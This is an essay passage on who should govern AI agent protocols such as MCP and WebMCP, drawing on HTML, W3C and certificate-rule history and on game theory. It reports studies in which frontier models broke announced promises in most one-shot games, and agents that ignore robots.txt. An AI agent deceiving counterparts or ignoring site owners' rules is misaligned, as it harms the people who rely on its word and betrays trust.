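| Who has the final say | The Steering Group, by consensus or three of four votes | The Lead Maintainers |
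| Changing the governance rules | All four companies must agree | The Lead Maintainers propose, six of eight approve, and LF Projects must agree |
| Reasons for a final decision | Not required | The Lead Maintainers should explain their reasoning publicly |
| Patents | Contributors license patents on their own text, and participants on whole drafts unless they name exceptions | Contributors license patents on what they contribute, under the Apache 2.0 licence |

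MCP in 2026 is closer to the WHATWG of 2004, when Hickson made the final decisions on the text, than to the WHATWG of today. MCP also has no equivalent of WHATWG's requirement that members build a browser engine, so a teacher or an accessibility specialist could in theory become a Core Maintainer. But the project chooses people for expertise and "alignment with MCP's direction", and most people with the time to acquire that expertise probably work for companies that use MCP.

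Because seats belong to individuals, Anthropic cannot simply appoint a successor if one of its employees leaves. But holding a seat as an individual does not make someone independent of the company that pays them. WHATWG's agreement is more explicit about company ties, stating that each representative is there to look after a company's interests.

### Working implementations first

In October 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation's *Maintainer Roundtable at AGNTCon* reported a discussion in Amsterdam between Soria Parra, Cooper, Kuba Herczyński of Google and Idit Levine of the software company Solo.io. One theme was that "Standards should be built on working implementations". WHATWG's founders similarly wanted the HTML standard to describe what browsers do.

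MCP's maintainers apply the idea through extensions. All Things Open reported from another conference that they try out an approach as an extension and move only "durable patterns" into the core protocol. An Anthropic maintainer said they could use extensions to explore delegated authentication, in which an agent proves that it may act for somebody.

This should catch many bad designs before everyone depends on them, which W3C failed to do with XHTML 2. It also favors companies with popular products, which can test an idea on millions of users and present the results. A hospital or a consumer group may know just as well what an agent should be allowed to do, but it has no implementation to show.

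The Amsterdam panel considered identity the biggest unsolved problem. People usually get access to a system slowly, after checks, and then keep broad rights for years. Agents need narrow rights that are quick to get and easy to withdraw. The panel thought that OAuth 2.1, which MCP uses for authorisation, had been designed around people, and that A2A was already building in some of what agents need.

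### Tools inside a web page

Browser makers and AI developers are working on the same proposal in WebMCP. An agent using an ordinary web page has to find the right box or button from a screenshot or the page's code, and a change of layout can confuse it. WebMCP lets the page offer its functions to the agent directly. In the example given in Microsoft's *Expose site actions to AI agents with WebMCP* (2026), an airline booking site offers a tool for finding flights. A simplified version of the script might be:

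```
document.modelContext.registerTool({
  name: "search_flights",
  description: "Find flights between two airports",
  inputSchema: flightSearchInputs,
  execute: searchFlights
});
```

The browser keeps a list of the page's tools. When an agent calls `searchFlights`, the browser runs it in the open page, where the user may already be logged in. Web developers can also turn an existing HTML form into a tool by adding a few attributes. This is WebMCP's declarative version, and the script above is the imperative version. Despite its name, WebMCP borrows little from MCP beyond the idea of tools with names, descriptions and inputs.

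Kostiainen of Intel, who chairs W3C's Web Machine Learning Community Group, announced in September 2025 that the group would take on the *WebMCP* proposal. WHATWG set up the same kind of informal group at W3C in 2012. The *WebMCP* draft has one editor from Microsoft and two from Google, and states that it is neither a W3C standard nor on the way to becoming one.

The group also has links to AAIF. An engineer from Block who was working with Anthropic on MCP joined the group's meeting in December 2025 (minutes, W3C, 2025). By January he had helped write a coordination plan (W3C, 2026). Under the plan, the two specifications would develop separately, but WebMCP would list the parts of MCP that applied to it and stay aligned with them. In May the group resolved to ask W3C's architecture, security and privacy groups for early reviews (later minutes, W3C, 2026).

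Browser makers made WebMCP available through origin trials, which let registered websites use an unfinished feature with ordinary visitors for a limited time. Chrome was offering a trial by August 2026, according to Chrome for Developers' *WebMCP* page, and Microsoft had one for Edge, from version 159, by 2 December.

*WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents* (Nabors, 2026) reports that OpenAI also supports WebMCP in the browser built into ChatGPT. In September OpenAI ran a competition to get developers to use WebMCP, with Google Chrome, Cloudflare and Shopify among its partners. Nabors warned developers that the draft was still changing. The editors had removed several functions that spring and moved the whole interface to a different place in the DOM.

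Website owners have their own interests in how agents use their sites. Shopify, whose customers are merchants, has put WebMCP tools on many of its online shops. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over an agent that shopped on Amazon for its users. Amazon won an order keeping the agent out but lost it on appeal in August 2026, and the case continues. A site can decline to offer WebMCP tools, but an agent can still try to use the site's buttons.

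### Apple's objection and Mozilla's interest

Apple's WebKit team formally opposed WebMCP on 11 June 2026, according to *WebMCP's open question, answered from accessibility* (neilosman-com.pages.dev, 2026). In a statement for the team, which appears in Grigsby's *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users* (2026), Mike Wyrzykowski argued that a page that is hard for agents to use has a gap in its markup. He said page authors should be able to close that gap with HTML and ARIA, W3C's attributes for describing a page to assistive software, because disabled people would then benefit too.

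The statement, quoted in hidde.blog's *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics*, also pointed out that an agent chooses a tool by its name and description, and nothing guarantees that the tool does what its description says. The same is true of buttons, since a dishonest site can write "Search" on a button that places an order.

Apple's first argument is harder to answer. If a site can serve agents through tools that people never see, its owner has less reason to repair the page that people use. Farolino, who works on WebMCP at Google, replied in August that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all settled on letting models call functions directly, and that Apple's own Siri controls Mac applications through a similar system even though those applications are known for being accessible. The reply is fair, since Apple evidently did not find accessible interfaces sufficient on its own computers,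 but it does not show that website owners would keep improving their pages.

Farolino also gave figures from Chrome's trial, which appear in W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026), the public record of a review by W3C's Technical Architecture Group (TAG). Sites had registered tools about 172 million times with the imperative version and about 20,000 times with the declarative one, a ratio of about 8,600 to 1. The figures suggest a strong preference, but they are not a count of developers. A page registers its tools again each time it loads, so a few large shopping platforms could account for most of the total. Marcos Cáceres, a TAG member who had also contributed to WebKit's position, thought that JavaScript developers would use any JavaScript interface they were given.

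The evidence on speed is more direct. Idan Levin told the TAG that in his company's public benchmark, agents using the page's normal controls took four to five times as long as agents using WebMCP, and used about five to ten times as many tokens (the units of text that models process). The company supports WebMCP, but its results roughly match the figures Farolino cited from other developers.

Mozilla has moved towards support. In June one of its reviewers proposed a neutral position. Farolino reported that by August Mozilla agreed that agents needed something beyond better HTML, and supported the imperative version in particular. In October he wrote that Google was changing the interface to win Mozilla's backing. Mozilla's updated position was still pending on 26 October.

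That position matters because Chrome and Edge share an engine, so Google and Microsoft together provide only one independent implementation. Mozilla would provide the second. If WebMCP were ever proposed as a WHATWG standard, two implementations would satisfy the general rule, unless WHATWG also treated Apple's objection as a veto.

### A divided review at W3C

The TAG could not agree on WebMCP. In June, Cáceres told colleagues it might have "the most significant impact on web architecture I've seen". Christian Liebel, another member, liked the proposal. In September he recommended that the group report no consensus and explain both views.

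The two sides disagreed about what to compare WebMCP with. At a meeting in August, Farolino argued that agents already use the web and can already enter someone's private data on the wrong site, and that no web interface can prevent this alone. Sarah Drasner, who also spoke for the proposal, said it would improve on agents that scrape pages. Matthew Atkinson of the TAG answered that building WebMCP into browsers would make agents part of the web platform, so W3C should expect it to be safer than current practice. Lola Odelola noted that the ranking of constituencies puts users before authors.

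Farolino is right about the existing risks, but a feature that makes agents faster and cheaper will lead people to use them more. The draft still offers little protection. Nabors described labels that identify tools that change nothing and text from untrusted sources, but an agent may ignore these labels. A function for pausing to ask the user had a name but no specified behaviour.

On 26 October Liebel published the TAG's interim views. The group saw value in WebMCP but feared a "web for agents" that people could no longer use by ordinary means. Some members wanted the declarative version finished before browsers released the imperative one. The group also asked whether WebMCP could still be renamed, perhaps to "Tools", since it has so little to do with MCP. It wanted its concerns addressed before WebMCP shipped, although its members had not agreed on how much each one mattered.

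The TAG's members knew their verdict might change little. Several remembered groups that had been told "satisfied with concerns" and ignored the concerns, so they spent part of October looking for a different label. Hadley Beeman said in September that "it will happen despite us" if the TAG opposed WebMCP, but did not think that was a reason to back down. Cáceres replied that agents on the web might be inevitable, but that they would not necessarily work through WebMCP. He wanted W3C to start again with a workshop and a new group, as it usually does for new work.

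### W3C, IETF and NIST

The formal standards bodies are mostly fitting their work around what the developers have built. W3C's staff see strong industry interest in WebMCP and have been trying to form a working group on how pages communicate with agents in browsers, which could put such work on the standards track. W3C's *Web & AI Interest Group Charter* (2025) provides for a report on the risks and opportunities of the "agentic web", but the group cannot write Recommendations. W3C's *public-new-work@w3.org from April 2026 by subject* (2026) announces a workshop with GS1, the organisation behind product barcodes, on e-commerce for people and AI agents, planned for September 2026. MCP already relies on OAuth for authorisation. OAuth is a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's basic protocols. In the quarter before October 2026, NIST, the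 US government's standards agency, joined as an associate of AAIF, the foundation that the developers set up.

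## Where the HTML precedent fits AI agents and where it fails

People who write about agent protocols often compare them with the web, but few discuss how browser makers took HTML from W3C. Most use the early web to show what shared formats can achieve. Search Engine Journal's *MCP, A2A, NLWeb, And AGENTS.md* compares the new protocols with HTTP, HTML and W3C. The position paper *Collaborative Agentic AI Needs Interoperability Across Ecosystems* (2025) proposes a "Web of Agents" that would need only minimal standards and reuse existing infrastructure. An executive of the Agentic AI Foundation preferred the examples of cloud computing, mobile phones and open networking.

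Others compare AI to the browser wars. Zeldman, in *AI, Disruption, and Standards*, advertised a panel on how "best viewed in Netscape" had become "best experienced in one assistant". The panel summary added that activists would need new methods because the balance of power is so different. *Designing With Web Standards* treats ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot as the new browsers, and Mozilla's *Owners, not renters* compares AI's new role as an intermediary to Internet Explorer's former dominance. These are good arguments for shared standards, but they don't settle who should control those standards.

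### Five points of comparison

| | HTML | Agent protocols | Basis for the answer on agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can developers ship without a formal body's consent? | Yes | Yes | Sources |
| Does existing content force compatibility? | Strongly | Weakly so far | Mostly inference |
| Can outsiders test conformance? | Yes | Yes for messages, much less for behaviour | Sources on behaviour, inference on messages |
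| How many independent implementers are there? | Three engines | Many for the protocols, but three model families behind most agents | Sources |
| Do those harmed have a seat? | They can comment but not vote | They can comment, and some can buy a board seat with no vote on MCP | Sources, with an inference about who is harmed |

AI developers don't need permission to ship. Hemanth, a developer who has built servers for Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), counted one year from MCP's announcement to open governance, without any IETF working group. TCP/IP, the internet's basic protocols, took nine years from paper to deployment. When OpenAI announced support for MCP, Ftrain's *Will AI Eat Tech, or Will Tech Eat AI?* said that if both companies support something, "that's that".

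An earlier set of agent standards, from a body called FIPA, never reached the scale of the open web. Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues (2025), in *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI*, attribute this mainly to the agents of the time, which were not capable enough to make anybody want complex standards. FIPA's failure is therefore a poor parallel to XHTML 2 and weak evidence against formal standards bodies.

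The biggest technical difference between the two cases is compatibility. Browser engine makers have to accommodate decades of old mistakes, as the blog apenwarr explains. MCP's maintainers broke compatibility with their earlier design in July 2026, less than two years after its release. They could do so because companies still maintain most of the software that uses MCP, whereas many old web pages have no one to fix them. A language model can also still use a tool after its description is reworded, while a browser needs the exact tag.

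Agent developers can therefore correct a bad design more easily than WHATWG can. But the need to keep old pages working also restrained browser makers, and developers of agent protocols are less restrained in this way. That restraint will probably grow as companies build on the protocols and stop updating what they built. Xiong and colleagues note that interoperability depends on lasting processes for versions, conformance and change control as well as on message formats.

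A tester can easily check a message by sending a server a tool call and seeing whether the reply has the right fields, much as Web Platform Tests checks a browser. Behaviour is harder to test. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three frontier models announce their moves in six different games and then act. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly all its announcements in another. A browser that builds the right tree from a piece of faulty markup will do so every time, but an agent that keeps its word in a test may not keep it elsewhere.

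Anybody can write an MCP server, but an agent's behaviour comes largely from its model, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that almost all the agents it covered relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could therefore decide among themselves much of how agents behave, as three engine makers can for browsers. The parallel isn't exact, because a company that builds an agent on somebody else's model can change the agent's behaviour with instructions and further training.

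Outsiders have a weak position in both cases. When a group of web developers proposed the `picture` element, which lets a page offer different images for different screens, WHATWG "practically dismissed" it in favour of a vague design of its own, according to A List Apart. WHATWG accepted the developers' version only after a long campaign. At AAIF, a founding platinum membership cost $350,000, according to *Agentic AI Foundation* (Willison, 2025), but even a membership at that level buys no vote on MCP's text.

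The people at risk are also different. A person who dislikes Chrome can install Firefox, but a hotel cannot choose which agents its customers send, and a person misled by somebody else's agent never chose that agent. The 2007 ranking, which put users first, has no obvious place for the hotel or the misled person. This is an inference from how agents work, but it seems the most important of the five differences.

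### Formats and conduct

HTML, MCP and A2A are mostly format standards, which specify how people and programs write and read documents or messages. A conduct standard specifies how a party must behave, for example that an agent must keep its agreements. Format standards need little enforcement once established. Web authors and engine makers were in a coordination game, so neither side gained by departing alone from a language both were using.

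A promise to behave well is different. Suppose two delivery companies use agents from different developers, and the agents agree to share spare space in the companies' vans. To cooperate is to report the space honestly. To defect is to hide your own space and use the other company's. Both developers have publicly promised that their agents will cooperate. The table uses the values 5, 3, 1 and 0 from the prisoner's dilemma in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), with agent A's payoff first:

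| | Agent B cooperates | Agent B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A does better by defecting either way, and so does B. Both end up with 1, although both would prefer 3.

The developers' promises don't change these payoffs, and neither would a standard they had both signed. In a coordination game, an announcement helps if the players believe it. Here, belief gives A more reason to defect, because A gains 2 by defecting against an agent it trusts to cooperate, but only 1 by defecting against an agent that defects.

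Real models often behave this way. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tested frontier models in games played only once, where each model announced its move before making it. The models broke their public promises in 56.6% of scenarios on average. In games with two possible moves, they took more than 70% of the opportunities to profit by breaking a promise. In most cases their written reasoning showed no awareness that they were breaking one. Newer models may do better, and the games are artificial, but a developer should not assume that its agent will keep its promises.

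Shi and colleagues also found that some models treated an announcement as binding while others treated it as mere talk, and that this difference gave some models higher payoffs throughout the ten rounds. A format standard could keep agents from misreading each other by including a field that marks a message as a binding commitment, but the incentive to break the commitment would remain.

A good objection to the table is that an agent need not pursue the highest payoff. A developer could train it to keep its word even when its user would gain by breaking it. That would solve the problem between the two agents but create the same problem between their developers. Customers may prefer the agent that gets them better deals, so each developer has some reason to train its agent a little less strictly than its rivals do.

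### Monitoring, penalties and repeated dealings

Suppose that somebody catches a defecting agent with probability *q* and imposes a penalty *F*. Defecting gains at most 2, so cooperation is the better choice whenever

*qF* > 2.

If monitors catch half of all defections, the penalty must be more than 4. If they catch one in ten, it must be more than 20, four times the best payoff in the table. Monitoring without a penalty achieves nothing in a single deal.

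Repeated dealings can replace a penalty. Let *p* be the chance, after each deal, that the same two parties will deal again. Suppose each cooperates until the other defects, then always defects. An agent that keeps cooperating gets 3 per deal, for an expected total of 3 / (1 − *p*). One that defects first gets 5 once and 1 in every later deal, for an expected total of 5 + *p* / (1 − *p*). Cooperating is at least as good if *p* is 1/2 or more. At *p* = 0.9, for example, the expected total is 30 for cooperating and 14 for defecting.

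This assumes that each side always notices a defection. If it notices only a share *q* of them and otherwise carries on as before, the condition becomes

*p* ≥ 1 / (1 + *q*).

Cooperation is possible only if the chance of another deal is at least 67% when half of defections are noticed, or at least 91% when one in ten is noticed. Even then it isn't guaranteed, because two agents that expect each other to always defect will both defect.

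Mistakes make all of this harder. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026), agents sometimes make the wrong move by accident, so the other side cannot be certain that a bad move was deliberate. An agent that never forgives would end a useful relationship over an error. Talking may help, since *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* argues that non-binding messages make repeated play more stable. But agents that use A2A need not show each other how they work, so an agent that receives an apology has little way to check whether it is sincere.

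AI developers have one advantage, which is that their agents will deal with each other millions of times, even if two particular users deal only once. A developer could therefore acquire a reputation, provided that others can tell whose agent they are dealing with. Cryptographically signing requests makes an agent's identity hard to fake, but ChatGPT Agent was the only system in the 2025 index that did so.

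### The rule on certificate lifetimes

Browser makers have enforced a rule on other companies' conduct. When a browser connects to a website, it checks a certificate, a small file that shows the browser has reached the real site. Companies called certificate authorities issue these files. Makers of browsers and operating systems decide which authorities their software will trust.

Long-lived certificates are convenient for site owners but risky for visitors. If a domain changes hands, the previous owner can impersonate the new one until the old certificate expires. Mozilla's *Reducing TLS Certificate Lifespans to 398 Days* (2020) gives this risk as one reason for a shorter limit, and faster replacement of weak cryptography across the web as another.

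The authorities and the software makers write common rules in the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body. A ballot needs two thirds of the authorities' votes and a majority of the software makers' votes. In February 2017 the authorities rejected a limit of about one year on certificate lifetimes by 24 votes to 1, according to Helme. In 2019 Google proposed cutting the maximum from 825 days to 398. The Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019) shows that all seven software makers that voted were in favour, but only 11 authorities were, with 20 against, and the proposal needed 21 of their votes to pass.

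The opponents had reasonable objections. Bailey (2019) wrote in *Ballot SC22* that Entrust, a certificate authority, considered the security problems hypothetical and had seen no full analysis of the benefits. DigiCert, another authority, had polled its customers, site owners who had no vote of their own. Of those who responded, 81% opposed the ballot, and 70% had no automatic way to replace certificates, so a shorter limit meant more manual work for them.

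Apple then acted alone. On 3 March 2020 it announced in *About upcoming limits on trusted certificates* (Clint Wilson, 2020) that certificates issued from 1 September could last no more than 398 days. It warned that sites with longer ones might fail to load on its devices. Few customers would buy a certificate that did not work on an iPhone, so Apple did not need the authorities' votes.

Mozilla followed. Ben Wilson (2020) reported in *Ballot SC31* that many authorities disliked how the requirement came about, but all of them said they would comply by September. He added that changes to Mozilla's policy "do not need to be done via consensus". In the same discussion, Ryan Sleevi of Google argued that the forum existed to make the software makers' requirements easy to audit, not to replace them.

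In July 2020 the authorities approved the limit by 15 votes to 4, as part of a package of rules that the software makers had already adopted (CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC031* (2020)). Seven of the 15 had voted against the limit ten months earlier. In April 2025 Apple's proposal to reduce it to 47 days by March 2029 passed; no authority voted against it, although five abstained (CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025)).

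Monitoring was also easy, because public logs record new certificates and anyone can search them. After the rule took effect, Sleevi reported in *GoDaddy* that the certificate authority GoDaddy had issued certificates that were valid for too long, and linked to an example. GoDaddy had to address the problem on Mozilla's public bug tracker.

### Who could refuse an agent

The certificate rule was unusually easy to enforce because a browser can check the dates in the file before it relies on the certificate. An agent's offer does not show whether the agent will honor it. Apple was also restricting other companies, whereas an AI developer that enforced a conduct standard would often have to restrict itself.

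Websites can try to turn agents away, but the 2025 index found that browser-based agents often ignore robots.txt, the file in which a site tells automated visitors what to leave alone. Companies that carry traffic for many websites have more power to block them. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloudflare, which handles over 16% of global internet traffic, began in July 2025 to block AI crawlers that lacked explicit permission. But that dispute was about money, since Anthropic's crawler had been fetching 73,000 pages for every visitor it sent back. Cloudflare has good reason to get its customers paid but much less reason to police promises between agents, and it would never see most of those promises.

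Bandara and colleagues want agents to state in each request who they are, whom they represent and what they intend, much as browsers already identify themselves. This would help sites treat honest agents better. A dishonest agent could lie unless the standard also required signatures and somebody kept a record of which signers had broken their agreements.

The companies that supply the models come closest to Apple's position. OpenAI, Anthropic or Google could cut off a customer whose agent misbehaved, and that customer would have few alternatives of similar quality. None of them can cut off a rival's own agent. They could tell their agents not to deal with the rival's agent, but their users would lose those deals, and a company might invent misconduct as an excuse to shut out a competitor.

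Payment companies are another possibility. Petrova and colleagues list agent payment protocols from Visa, Mastercard and Stripe, and a card network could refuse purchases by agents with a bad record. That would protect a hotel from false bookings but wouldn't help the two delivery companies, whose agents exchange information rather than money.

### W3C's note on user agents

In *User Agents* (2026), dated 22 October, W3C's Technical Architecture Group named three duties that a user agent owes the person using it: protection, honesty and loyalty. "User agent" is an old term for a browser, but the group also applied it to generative AI systems that act on websites for someone.

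Under the duty of protection, an agent that books flights should reveal only information about its user that the booking requires and the user is happy to share. Honesty means telling the user what it did, what sources it relied on and how things turned out. Loyalty means putting the user's interests above everyone else's, including those of the company that made the agent. The company may charge for its service, but it may not obstruct a user who wants to switch to a competitor.

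The group partly addressed whether a loyal agent must break an agreement whenever its user would gain by it. It wrote that a user agent can help its user make a "credible commitment" by accepting a restriction that a page requires before providing a service, and that keeping to the restriction afterwards is not disloyal. Its example was EME, in which the browser refuses to help copy a film that the user has chosen to watch. The group acknowledged that many people consider EME a mistake.

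This answer is sensible, but it only permits an agent to keep a commitment. The group also applied it only to commitments to web pages, not to promises between agents. An agent could fulfil all three duties and still hide its spare van space from the other company.

The note is not binding and carries no patent commitments. Its status section states that such notes "are not endorsed by W3C nor its Members". The group expects other standards to turn the duties into specific requirements, which implementers would then have to adopt. An earlier W3C draft also relied on competition, arguing that browsers which stop serving their users should lose in the marketplace, but the final version omits that passage. Competition would in any case protect only an agent's users, because the people on the other side of a deal cannot switch to a competing agent.

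### Whether developers should lead

The strongest argument for letting developers lead is that only they can put a conduct standard into effect. If no developer trains its models to follow a rule, the rule will go unused, as XHTML 2 did. Developers also see how agents behave across millions of tasks, and a few developers can agree quickly. An inclusive process does not guarantee a useful result. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) quotes a critic who called openness the "noblest aim, and fatal flaw" of OSI, a formal project that lost to the internet's protocols. In the certificate case, a few companies imposed a safety rule that a broader body had rejected twice, and the rule's opponents eventually accepted it.

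But the browser makers had different incentives. Apple gave up very little when it limited certificates. An AI developer that promises not to defect even when defecting would be profitable gives up that profit, and it does best if its rivals keep the same promise while it secretly breaks it. Speed and technical skill don't remove that incentive.

Critics of developer-led standards can point to the same incentives. Companies that write the rules for their own agents will be tempted to choose rules that are easy to pass and hard to check. The index found their safety reporting inconsistent and selective even without a standard to satisfy. People harmed by agents would have no vote, and developers would probably have the final say on appeals, as browser makers do at WHATWG.

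Defenders can rightly answer that a formal body would be no better at enforcement. A W3C Community Group has urged everyone involved to standardise agent protocols through W3C, but W3C could not get browser makers to support `longdesc`, and its members approved EME over EFF's objections. But outsiders do not need to control a standard's text to run the tests, publish a record of broken agreements and hear complaints from people who are not customers of any AI company. Courts and regulators could then use that record to impose penalties, which a standards body cannot do.
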